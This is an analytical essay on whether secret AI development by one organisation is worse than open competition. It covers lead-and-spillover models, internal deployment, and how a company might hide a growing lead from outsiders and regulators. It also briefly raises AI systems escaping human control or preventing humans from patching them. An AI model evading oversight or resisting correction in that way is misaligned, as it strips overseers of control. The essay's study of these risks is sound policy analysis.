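# Is secret AI development by one organisation worse than open competition among developers?

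## What is being compared, and where the question comes from

Whoever first builds very advanced AI may gain great power from it, and may do great harm by getting it wrong. People who worry about this have long disagreed over how development should be arranged. Some think the worst arrangement is a single organisation working in secret, because outsiders could not tell how far ahead it was or what it meant to do. Others are more afraid of open competition, in which several developers work at once and learn from one another's published results, because careless and malicious people can read those results too.

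Both sides of the dispute appeared in a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. A user called BrandonReinhart posted *SIAI – An Examination*, a review of the tax filings of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The filings included a record of a $118,803 theft in 2009. One commenter remarked that code is not much harder to steal than money, and wanted the institute to guard its research as strictly as laboratories guard the most dangerous pathogens. By contrast, another complained that the institute planned an AI that would take over the world and was keeping its techniques from anyone who might criticise them.

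Under that complaint, a commenter wrote that the problem is "one organisation with dubious values" getting far ahead of everyone else, and that such a lead would probably come from secrecy. To the commenter, openness seemed more likely to put developers on equal terms, which would give the good ones an excellent chance of winning. The commenter would leave secret projects to the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, and IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies.

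Another commenter answered that the secrets to fear are those of organisations that already have dubious values. In the commenter's view, openness by good developers makes things worse, because those organisations can read the published work while still keeping their own secret.

The disagreement came back in December 2015, when OpenAI launched with openness as part of its public identity. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagined a Dr. Good who discovers the principles of AI and puts the plans online, but waits to build a superintelligence until the safety work is done. A Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and switches one on. The essay concluded that if everything is public, the most careless person in the world sets the pace. It called this a tradeoff and said openness would be beneficial if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. Hibbard (2016), in *A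 Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied in support of a petition for transparency that aimed to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, analysed the subject at length and knew of no earlier academic work directly on it.

### One developer or several, secret or open

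The two commenters of 2011 were arguing about two questions at once. Secrecy concerns who can see the work, and the number of developers concerns who does it. Either can change while the other stays the same, which gives four combinations:

| | Outsiders see little of the work | Outsiders see most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | A state programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | A public international laboratory like CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva |
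| Several developers | Today's leading AI companies | AI research as Bostrom described it in 2017 |

Secret development here means building AI while hiding its existence, abilities or aims from the public, and usually from rivals and most of government. A single project is one organisation, private or state, that does all the frontier work (work on the most capable systems) in a country or the world. Such a project may be secret, or it may publish its results, as a laboratory modelled on CERN would.

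The bottom row has changed a good deal since Bostrom wrote. At that time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the source code, and he described the openness of most leading developers as "high but not maximal". Today's leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still compete but keep most of their methods private. From here on, open competition means that each developer can see roughly what the others can do and can learn from published work. Rivals can partly see what today's companies can do, because the companies sell their models and anyone can try them, but they can learn much less about how the models were made.

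Comparing one secret developer with open competition therefore means comparing opposite corners of the table. The two differ in both secrecy and the number of developers, and it is easy to credit one difference with the effects of the other. Evidence that mistakes go unnoticed in closed laboratories counts against several secretive companies as much as against one secret project. An argument that no organisation should hold so much power also applies to the public international laboratory, though perhaps with less force. Bostrom draws a similar distinction for the world after advanced AI arrives. He uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one coordinated decision-making body at the top. A singleton could carry out the wishes of many people or of very few, so a person can consistently want one and still oppose a small group taking control of the future.

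### What a developer can be open about

Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and the organisation's goals. A developer can be open about some of these but not others.

A developer can be open about one part of its work and secret about another. Large companies have released the software platforms on which much of the field builds its systems, but releasing a platform doesn't reveal what the company is building with it. Published papers explain methods, often without the code that another laboratory would need to repeat the work quickly. A developer might post a huge collection of training text without saying how it trains on it. It might publish a technique for catching a model that misbehaves, but not disclose how strong the unreleased model used to test the technique was. A company can announce a record score on a public test and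 keep the method it used to achieve it entirely private. A defence ministry could openly state its goal of using AI for military superiority and classify everything else.

Each kind of openness also comes in degrees. Bostrom points out that even the most open laboratories of 2017 could have gone further by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings, or by hiring out their staff to help other groups. He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but he is warier of openness about code and science because of how it may affect competition.

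Another kind, open weights, has become important since he made his list. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they are open if anyone can download them, run the model and change it. Open weights do not include the training data or code, so a developer can release them and still keep secret how it made the model. Unlike a paper, though, they give other people a working system.

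Some writers use "openness" in a more political sense. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay, *The Weapon of Openness*, that secrecy in technological rivalry does more harm than good in the long run. He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions", according to *thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By that definition, a developer could be quite open without releasing any code, provided the public knew what its systems could do and what it wanted them for. The 2011 commenters seem to have had code and techniques in mind, so a person could agree with Kantrowitz and still side with the commenter who thought publication helps the wrong people.

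### Leads and races

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of the next, measured in months of ordinary research. If the lead is six months, the runner-up would need six months at its normal pace to reach the leader's current position. The definition specifies ordinary research because a developer that uses its own AI for research might cover the same ground in less time. Spillover is the part of one developer's progress that rivals obtain through publication, copying, staff moves or theft, and it shortens the lead.

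Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside its own organisation, before or without public release. It is the main reason secrecy is a concern even with companies that sell to the public, because their staff may already be working with something better than what customers can see.

A race is competition in which developers cut safety work to be first. Companies can compete without racing in this sense, for instance on price or when customers punish unsafe products. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all opposition. Nobody knows how many months' lead that would take, and it presumably depends on what the AI can do in those months. For example, a year's lead in translation software would not be enough.

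### Worse in what way

Bostrom divides the long-term danger into a control problem (how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend) and a political problem (how to get the people these systems empower to use them for the common good). Splitting these problems into four outcomes helps in comparing secrecy with competition.

The developers may lose control of the AI, which then pursues ends that nobody chose. A few people may keep control of it and use it to seize power. *open source weaponry* (2025), a LessWrong post, warns that superintelligence loyal to a small group could make a stable dictatorship possible, and strongly favours having several developers whose values and capabilities the public knows. Many people may also misuse AI independently. Bostrom gives the example of a destructive microorganism that becomes cheap to engineer while protection against it stays prohibitively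 expensive. In a world with many independent actors, one of them will probably release it eventually, by accident or on purpose. AI may also lead to war. Bostrom mentions the concern that military AI could set off arms races or lower the threshold for fighting, and a government that suspects a rival of secretly nearing a decisive advantage would have a motive to strike early.

People who agree on all the facts can still rank these outcomes differently. In the 2011 thread, one participant was less afraid of bad developers than of good ones who make mistakes, because the bad ones only want to rule the Earth for a little while, but the good ones want to fix the goals of the whole universe. Someone replied that an AI working perfectly well for somebody else is probably a greater danger to the individual than an accident. People with the first fear will judge any arrangement by how likely it is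 to produce errors, and people with the second by who owns the result.

The outcomes also differ in whether anyone gets a second chance. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts criminals who use open-weights models to hack people with a superintelligence that plans a sudden strike. The hacking might do billions of dollars of damage, but if the problem turned out to be real, companies would face lawsuits and a panicked public would ban such models. The superintelligence would give no such warning, so it would be foolish to wait and see. Hacking is a mild example of misuse, and an attack with an engineered microorganism might not allow a second chance either. Still, the contrast suggests that counting incidents is a poor way to compare secret development with open competition, because frequent harms that people can see and respond to may matter less than one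 they cannot undo.

The answer also depends on whose welfare counts. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to want the benefits of AI soon, and may accept some extra risk to get them. Someone who gives future generations equal weight has little reason to hurry and a strong reason to avoid a permanent disaster. Since Bostrom thinks openness would plausibly speed AI up a little, this moral difference alone could decide a close judgement.

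### What the case against secrecy depends on

The commenter who feared one organisation with dubious values was in effect claiming that a lead can grow without others noticing, that the wrong organisation will hold it, and that it will decide the outcome.

If outsiders can see the lead growing, rivals can hurry, governments can step in and the public can object, so secrecy loses most of what makes it distinctive. One argument for openness in the 2011 thread was that such secrets could not be kept. "Inductive inference", roughly the ability to learn patterns from data and predict what comes next, was estimated to be about 80% of the technical problem, and keeping it secret was "just a fantasy" because every mobile device would soon contain some version of it. If so, a hidden lead would have to come from the remaining fifth of the problem, or from something other than ideas, such as computing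 power or data.

Another participant put numbers on the worry about AI falling into the wrong hands, and admitted to exaggerating them for effect. The chance that the Singularity Institute's AI would be unfriendly (hostile or ruinous to human interests) was 80%, and for anyone else's AI it was over 99%. The institute had a 10% chance of building its AI first if it kept its designs secret, and under 1% if it published them. If "over 99%" is treated as 99% and "under 1%" as 1%, the chance of a friendly AI is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 2.9%, with secrecy, and 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.2%, with publication. The whole difference comes from the assumption that the institute is twenty times as likely as anyone else to build a friendly AI. If every developer had the same odds, it would not matter who won, and if the institute were the worse developer, its secrecy would do harm. Hibbard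 had taken a gloomier view of the likely developers in *SIAI critique* (2003). He expected the values of the largest AIs to be set by corporations seeking profit and governments seeking political and military power, rather than by the researchers who work for them. If he was right, AI may end up in the wrong hands whether or not the project is secret, and the commenter has to show that secrecy would put it in worse ones.

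The lead must also be large enough to have permanent effects. The commenter's historical evidence came from the software industry, where closed products had led to monopolies. Those monopolies did real damage, but competitors, courts and new technology can weaken them. An organisation with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent that, so the argument from secrecy holds only if the lead is that large, or if its holder can turn it into lasting power before anyone catches up.

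## How a developer can build a lead that others do not see

The 2011 commenters worried about secret ideas and code, but the usual worry now is internal deployment, in which a company trains an AI that is good at AI research, does not release it, and uses it to develop the next model. The company's lead may then grow every month while outsiders still judge the company by the products it sells.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) set out this worry in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They begin with a company's reasons for holding a system back. Researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in the business. A system that can do their job might take a company from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth far more than the income from selling access. Selling access would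 also let competitors use the system for their own research. The company may also keep quiet about its progress to avoid giving competitors a reason to hurry.

The withheld system then designs experiments, writes the code for them and helps to build a more capable system, which takes over the same job. Human researchers work alongside it at first, but their share of the work shrinks with each new system. Stix and colleagues expect companies to make each replacement as soon as the new system is ready.

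### Why results flow mostly one way

A company that publishes nothing can still read what others publish. If a university group posts a paper on a better way to filter training text, the company can try the method that week, and the AI system it has not released will probably help it do so faster. Outsiders do not hear about the better training methods that the company finds itself.

Rivals can't catch up just by publishing their research for one another, because the leader can learn the same things from their papers. To get closer, they need to learn from the leader's own work. This supports the 2011 commenter's view that openness by good developers helps the secretive ones.

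A few years ago, the largest companies still published some of their methods. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, notes that in 2020 OpenAI published details of the architecture, training recipe and data of its model GPT-3. In 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Now that such details mostly stay private, a secretive leader can still learn from academic papers and open-weights models, but it learns less from its closest competitors. If all the big companies are equally closed, using published research without sharing their own gives none of them an edge over the rest, but it puts the developers who publish at a disadvantage.

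Some knowledge seems to spread between companies anyway. Fist and colleagues think that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical trends well, so they expect publishing those trends to have little effect on who is ahead.

### A simple formula for the lead

The following formula is only an illustration, made up for this comparison and not taken from the literature:

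L(t) = L0 + (m − 1)t − kt

L0 is the lead at the start, in months of ordinary research, and t is the number of calendar months that have passed. The leader gets through m months of ordinary research in each calendar month, thanks to its withheld system. Rivals do one month of ordinary research per month, which accounts for the −1, and they recover a further k months of progress through spillover. Here are three cases, each starting from a lead of four months and running for six:

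| Speed-up (m) | Spillover (k) | Lead after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 + 6 − 0 = 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 4 + 1.2 − 1.8 = 3.4 |

The lead grows only if m − 1 is greater than k. In the bottom row, the leader loses ground even though it works 20% faster than everyone else and keeps most of its results to itself.

Secrecy alone lowers k but does not raise m, so a developer with perfect secrecy and no speed-up would stay four months ahead. Openness does not necessarily prevent a lead from growing, because if m is 2, rivals have to recover a whole month of progress every month to keep the gap from widening.

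A rough calculation by Stix and colleagues also gives a speed-up of 2. They take an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. They then suppose that a withheld system raises this to nine times as efficient each year. At that rate, the company would make an ordinary year's progress in half a year, because 9^0.5 = 3. The speed-up is therefore 2, although they describe it as tripling the rate of progress. The ninefold figure is an assumption, so the calculation estimates how much such a system would help a company but is not evidence that any company has one.

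The formula leaves out rivals' own AI systems. If the runner-up's system gives it a speed-up of 1.8, a leader with a speed-up of 2 adds only 0.2 months to its lead each month. A company gets far ahead when its withheld system is much more useful for research than any system its competitors are using, including those they withhold.

### How long visible leads last

Outsiders can at least measure the leads of released models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led the index between the end of that lead and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

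The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* took these figures as a sign that competition has become much fiercer. That may be right, but the figures track models, and a company's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any improvement in the score as a change of leader, even one that could easily be measurement error. Both points suggest that companies have held real leads for longer than seven weeks.

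Other comparisons look at how far behind the followers are:

| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weights models behind best closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models behind American ones (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

For the open-weights figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. If the open model must score strictly higher to count as having caught up, the lag is six months. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The lag has moved from three months to four in this time, which means that the followers' own work and spillover have together nearly kept up with the leaders. In the formula, m − 1 has been only slightly larger than k, at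 least for models that the public can use.

The gap between the leading companies is smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point lead means that voters would choose Anthropic's model over OpenAI's about 53% of the time. However, these votes are weak evidence of which model would be more useful for AI research.

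### Models that the public could not try

All these figures depend on release dates, and a company may have a model long before releasing it. Stix and colleagues collected what little is known about this. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A higher-scoring model came out about a year and a half after OpenAI first had GPT-4, although other companies presumably had unreleased models by then too. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a system that generates speech, in late 2022 and did not make it available until early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

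Delaying a release can be a sensible precaution. Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI for using the early version of Voice Engine for safety research. But outsiders are equally uninformed whatever the reason for the delay, and some companies may never release their intermediate systems. Safe Superintelligence has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence. It will very likely keep everything it makes before then internal, including systems that other people might already call human-level.

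Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 but made the model's existence public. In April it published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme had used the model before any public release, and that disclosures of software vulnerabilities had jumped. Outsiders can notice such a jump, but they learn little from it about how much the model helps Anthropic's own researchers.

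In early July, some three months after the system card came out, Epoch AI's index still had no score for the model. Epoch AI's data includes an early version with the score left blank, and the index ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first. So someone who relied on the index could not tell whether the top-ranked model was really in the lead. Epoch AI warns that closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low.

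### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most important number in the formula is m, and most of the public evidence about it comes from the companies themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, according to Anthropic, the people checking the code have become the bottleneck. The company cites Amdahl's law, which holds that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the parts that have not sped up. A company whose AI writes four-fifths of its code may therefore have an m much closer to 1 than to 5.

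*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects further estimates. Anthropic staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card thought that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported, and people can be badly wrong about their own productivity. A 2025 study, for example, found that AI tools made programmers less productive. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This figure is also self-reported, and it measures how much the staff use AI rather than how much they gain from it.

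Epoch AI made one measurement from outside OpenAI by examining the code of Codex, the company's programming tool. It found that contributors added code that would normally take very great effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This is consistent with a real speed-up, but the measurement covers one project, and writing software is only part of AI research.

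Cunningham and colleagues then ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more staff or chips. In their model it depends on three numbers multiplied together:

- how much algorithms improve as research effort grows. They put this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes one point better on the Epoch index. This is the unknown, x;
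- how many points AI gains as algorithms improve. They estimate about 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7.

Progress keeps speeding up if 1 × x × 6.5 is greater than 1, where x is the proportional increase in research productivity from each extra point. This requires x to be above roughly 0.15, or 15%.

To see how close we are to the threshold, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. The Anthropic survey suggests that productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, or about 9% a point, compounded. At the threshold of 15% a point, it would have risen more than ninefold, so the loop does not yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. The true figure is probably below 9%, because they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But they also believe the return on each point has been rising,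 and do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

A company can build a lead without passing that threshold. A steady m of 1.5 would be enough if k stayed below 0.5. Above the threshold, m would keep rising, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could then lead to very large differences in power.

Several things might stop m from rising for long. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs took up only 10%. Thousands of artificial researchers would be of limited use if they were all waiting for the same chips. AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two procedures, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that procedure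 came to need no computing power at all, training would become only twice as efficient. The leader would pull ahead once, and then spillover would start to shrink its lead.

The lead might also be narrow. A computer can quickly check the result of optimising an algorithm, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. A company could get far ahead in such work without being much better at anything that would help it overpower other people.

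### Whether outsiders would notice

Stix and colleagues think a company could go through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems very rapidly, without outsiders seeing any warning signs. They point out that large hardware purchases have been a useful signal of progress so far, but a company that improved mainly through better software wouldn't need to make them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that when a company releases a system, the public finds problems with it and the company often responds. Internal use produces no such signals, even though it shapes the systems the public gets later.

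The obvious objection is that investors, customers and staff would notice such a lead. Frontier AI costs billions of dollars, which is much easier to raise with a popular product and growing revenue. A company may also need to see how customers use its models to train better ones. Hundreds of employees would know about the lead, and some would talk.

The need for money is probably the best reason to doubt that a company could operate in complete secrecy. But it can hide a lead by selling models that are several months behind its best one, and investors will still see the users and revenue they are looking for. Larger improvements between releases might reveal the lead. If the company kept to its usual release schedule while its research accelerated, each new model would be a bigger improvement than the last, unless the company deliberately released weaker ones.

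As AI does more of the work, staff become less of an obstacle to secrecy. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, and a company can monitor AI workers completely and erase their memories. Stix and colleagues consider the possibility that only the leadership, or a few trusted researchers, would have access to the best system. Most employees would then know little more than the public. An employee who did raise the alarm would also have to convince people who have heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

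A developer may depend on hardware more than Stix and colleagues suppose. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have so far helped mostly in very large training runs. If that continues, a company with excellent secret algorithms will still need more and more chips to benefit from them, and anyone with satellite pictures can see a data centre being built.

Still, if the fast period lasts only a few months, the company will have built most of its data centres before it begins. A data centre that serves customers looks the same from above as one used for secret research. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how much computing power a company uses to run AI for its own research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on that.

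## Whether secrecy favours developers with bad aims

The 2011 commenter who feared "one organisation with dubious values" also thought such an organisation would be at a disadvantage, because well-intentioned developers could share their work and help one another. If it worked in secret, its only outside help would be what the others published.

### Sharing as a sign of good intent

Well-intentioned developers cannot help one another until they know who the others are. Anyone can claim to want the best for humanity, so the commenter looked for evidence that would be hard to fake and chose the sharing of valuable code, because giving it away is a sacrifice. Developers who share their code see one that doesn't as selfish, and give it no technical support.

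The commenter accepted that bad developers would gain some useful code, but thought losing the network's support would hurt them far more than the code would help. To get that support, they would have to pretend to have good aims. The commenter believed people are naturally good at spotting liars, so bad developers might even have to convince themselves that they meant well.

Sharing distinguishes well-intentioned developers from ill-intentioned ones only if the ill-intentioned ones lose more by it. Suppose the network's help is worth three months of research to any developer that gets it. A well-intentioned developer loses the equivalent of one month by sharing, because it doesn't much mind if another well-intentioned developer wins. An ill-intentioned developer loses the equivalent of five months, because its plan depends on being far ahead of everyone. Then only the well-intentioned developer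 gains overall by sharing. If each lost only one month, both would share, and nobody would learn anything about their aims.

In early research, years before anyone could win, an ill-intentioned developer probably loses very little by sharing. It can publish for a while, gain help and a good reputation, and stop when its work becomes valuable. Bostrom points out that a policy of openness isn't a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI if the developer can reverse it. He also gives a selfish reason for a company to let its researchers publish, which is that this makes it easier to hire talented young researchers who want to show future employers what they can do.

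In another online discussion, a defender of open-source AI argued that openness also makes developers behave better. If the people running an open-source project start to exploit its users, anyone can copy the code and carry on without them. The developers of LibreOffice, a free office suite, did this when they feared what Oracle would do with their project. A critic answered that this gets the causation backwards, because abusive organisations don't release their code. If the critic is right, openness does little to improve developers, but it helps others recognise good ones. It would become a less reliable sign if people trusted developers for being open, because abusive organisations would then have a reason to release something.

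In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard thought that openness could keep developers honest. Politicians and company directors act on behalf of other people, and are sometimes tempted to serve themselves instead. He argued that the people who design and pay for superhuman AI will in effect be acting for all of humanity, and that their temptation will be intense. He concluded that the public must be able to see what they are doing, including the design of the AI. In his 2016 reply to *Should AI Be Open?*, he cited Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. He hoped public opinion would turn against secret projects so strongly that the best developers would not want to work on them.

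That hope, like the 2011 commenter's network, depends on secrecy making it hard to get good help. In the article Hibbard was defending, he, Goertzel and colleagues claimed that even the greatest companies cannot match the range of people who work on a large open-source project such as Linux. But secrecy seems to have held AI companies back only a little so far. The leading ones stopped publishing most of their methods, and the best open-weights models are still about four months behind them. A rich company can hire the help that a network would refuse to give it. The comparison with open-weights models is not quite a fair test of the commenter's idea, since many developers who release their weights also keep their training methods private.

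### What a secretive developer can take

In *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander imagines two developers, the careful Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't worry about safety. If they were evenly matched, Dr. Amoral would build an AI first by skipping years of testing. Alexander had hoped that all the smartest researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good's team, giving it an advantage. But if that team publishes everything, Dr. Amoral gets the benefit of its work without joining.

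The online essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applied the same reasoning to a real organisation. It argued that Google's DeepMind had at least put some resources into safety research, but that OpenAI was sharing its results and so making it easier for unknown people and organisations to become close competitors. Some of them might care less about safety.

Defenders of openness have given several reasons why published work might not help bad developers much:

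- Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, observed that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous technical knowledge already in public. The people who join such groups tend not to be the ones who can turn that knowledge into working systems. Goertzel and Pitt were developing an open-source AI themselves, but admitted that nobody could say how far this protection extends.
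- In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, Hibbard argued that algorithms alone are not such a big advantage. A bad developer's AI would need data about the world, and others could detect it gathering the data.
- Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort. Companies do original research partly to build up the skill they need to keep up with other people's.

These reasons are much stronger grounds for ruling out a small gang than a large company or a defence ministry, which already has engineers, chips and data. Such an organisation may lack only the kind of idea that researchers publish.

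Bostrom's analysis of group size suggests that the effect depends on how large the ill-intentioned developers' groups are and how much computing power they have. If everyone keeps everything secret, each group must make every discovery itself, so a group twice as large is more than twice as likely to win. If everything is public and only one idea is missing, a group twice as large is only about twice as likely to find it. Openness then improves the chances of small groups, including fanatical ones. But if everyone has the ideas and computing power decides the winner, openness favours those who can afford the most chips.

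The critic who wrote about causation also listed four conditions that would have to hold before open-source AI could stop a disreputable organisation from getting a lasting advantage, and gave each a probability:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI never reaches a point where it suddenly improves itself | 0.4 |
| No bad organisation adds secret refinements to the shared code | 0.2 |
| Competing AIs balance one another at every stage | 0.05 |
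| No developer can get a more powerful AI by accepting less stable goals | 0.5 |

If we treat the conditions as independent and multiply their probabilities, the chance that all four hold is 0.2%. The defender of openness objected that a probability of 0.2 was far too high for the condition about secret refinements, since some organisations would certainly keep their code secret. That concedes the critic's main point. However, the four conditions are requirements for complete protection, and the defender claimed only that openness makes an even balance of power more likely, which could be true even if a few organisations cheat.

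The 2011 commenter also argued that most of the core techniques could not be kept secret anyway. If this is true, publishing them gives bad developers little that they would not have found elsewhere. But good developers also lose little by publishing them, so publication is weak evidence of their intentions. How a developer handled the valuable minority of techniques that it could hide would reveal more about its aims.

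### An illustration with five developers

If four well-intentioned developers and one ill-intentioned developer are equally strong, each has a 20% chance of taking the lead. The percentages for the other arrangements are assumptions chosen only to illustrate the argument.

| Arrangement | Chance that the ill-intentioned developer leads | Chance that a well-intentioned developer leads |
|---|---|---|
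| All five share everything | 20% | 80% |
| Four publish; the fifth copies them and hides its own work | 40% | 60% |
| The four share only with one another | 10% | 90% |
| All five work in secret and gain equally from it | 20% | 80% |
| There is one secret project and no rival | 0% or 100% | 100% or 0% |

When the fifth developer copies the others' work and hides its own, its chance of leading doubles to 40%, and the other four have 15% each. This requires it to become more than two and a half times as likely to lead as any one of them, which is a large advantage to gain from reading papers. A smaller advantage would still raise its chance of leading.

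When all five hide their work, the figure stays at 80%. Secrecy does harm in this way only if it raises the chances of ill-intentioned developers relative to everyone else's. It can just as easily do good. For example, if only one of the five were well-intentioned and it doubled its chance of leading by hiding its work, the chance of a well-intentioned leader would rise from 20% to 40%.

The four do best by sharing only with one another, but they have to know whom to let in. Suppose the fifth developer might fool them and join. It would then copy their work, and its chance of leading would go back up to 40%. If this happens with probability q, the chance of a well-intentioned leader is 0.9 − 0.3q. When q is above a third, that chance is below 80%, and the four would do better to share with nobody.

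The outcome of a single secret project depends on who runs it. If the leader were picked at random from the five, the chance of a good one would again be 80%. But the choice won't be random, and people who want power for bad reasons may try harder to get the job. When the 2011 commenter suggested leaving secret projects to the intelligence agencies, a puzzled participant asked whom the commenter was worried about, if not the NSA.

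A secret project that starts with good aims could still go wrong. Goertzel and Pitt distrust self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even if those elites are genuine saints. Someone might corrupt the project's leaders, outsiders might take it by force, or a member might leave with its secrets for money or power. Goertzel and Pitt prefer openness on balance, but call this an intuition and say neither approach is a panacea.

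Alexander was less worried about a single holder. He wrote that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Hibbard had already argued in 2008 that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison, because they are useful only for killing and harming people, and a government that used them would destroy productive capacity and lose legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would become more powerful without destroying anything it needed, and could also use the AI to stop others from building their own. If Hibbard is right, American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of how the owner of a superintelligence would behave.

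### Bad aims or honest mistakes

All of this assumes that good intentions lead to good results. The participant in the 2011 thread who was more afraid of well-meaning developers doubted that. Alexander went further, writing that if Dr. Evil used a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have managed to control it at all.

In the 2011 thread, the defender of openness replied by pointing to the history of accidents. Most accidents with machines seem to involve cars, with medical accidents second. In both cases people knowingly used a dangerous technology before its safety features were ready because it was so useful. The commenter expected the same to happen with AI, along with a general trend towards greater safety. But this history is reassuring only if people can still improve the next version after each accident.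 Alexander worried that an AI more powerful than us might prevent us from patching it.

Suppose that, in the five-developer example, well-intentioned developers mistakenly lose control of their AI half the time. If everyone shares, the chance of a good result falls from 80% to 40%. If the fifth developer hides its work and copies the others, the chance falls from 60% to 30%. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. So the more someone expects such mistakes, the less they should care about which developer secrecy favours, and the more they should care about whether secrecy makes mistakes more likely.

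Alexander and Hibbard also disagreed about how much time good developers would have to respond to Dr. Amoral. Alexander thought AI might go from the level of a cow to far beyond human level within weeks, leaving them no time. Hibbard expected gradual progress up to human level, then perhaps years or decades in which AI would still have to learn from experience. He thought democratic governments, which have the most resources, could use that time to win the race with an open-source design. As he predicted, people have had years to get used to AI below human level, but the leading companies do not use open designs.

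### How OpenAI became secretive

OpenAI began as an attempt to stop one company from getting too far ahead. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the same email, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world.

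When OpenAI launched that December, the journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman, and Alexander quoted the interview in his essay. Musk thought that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Altman promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He added that if there were only one dominant AI and Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract it.

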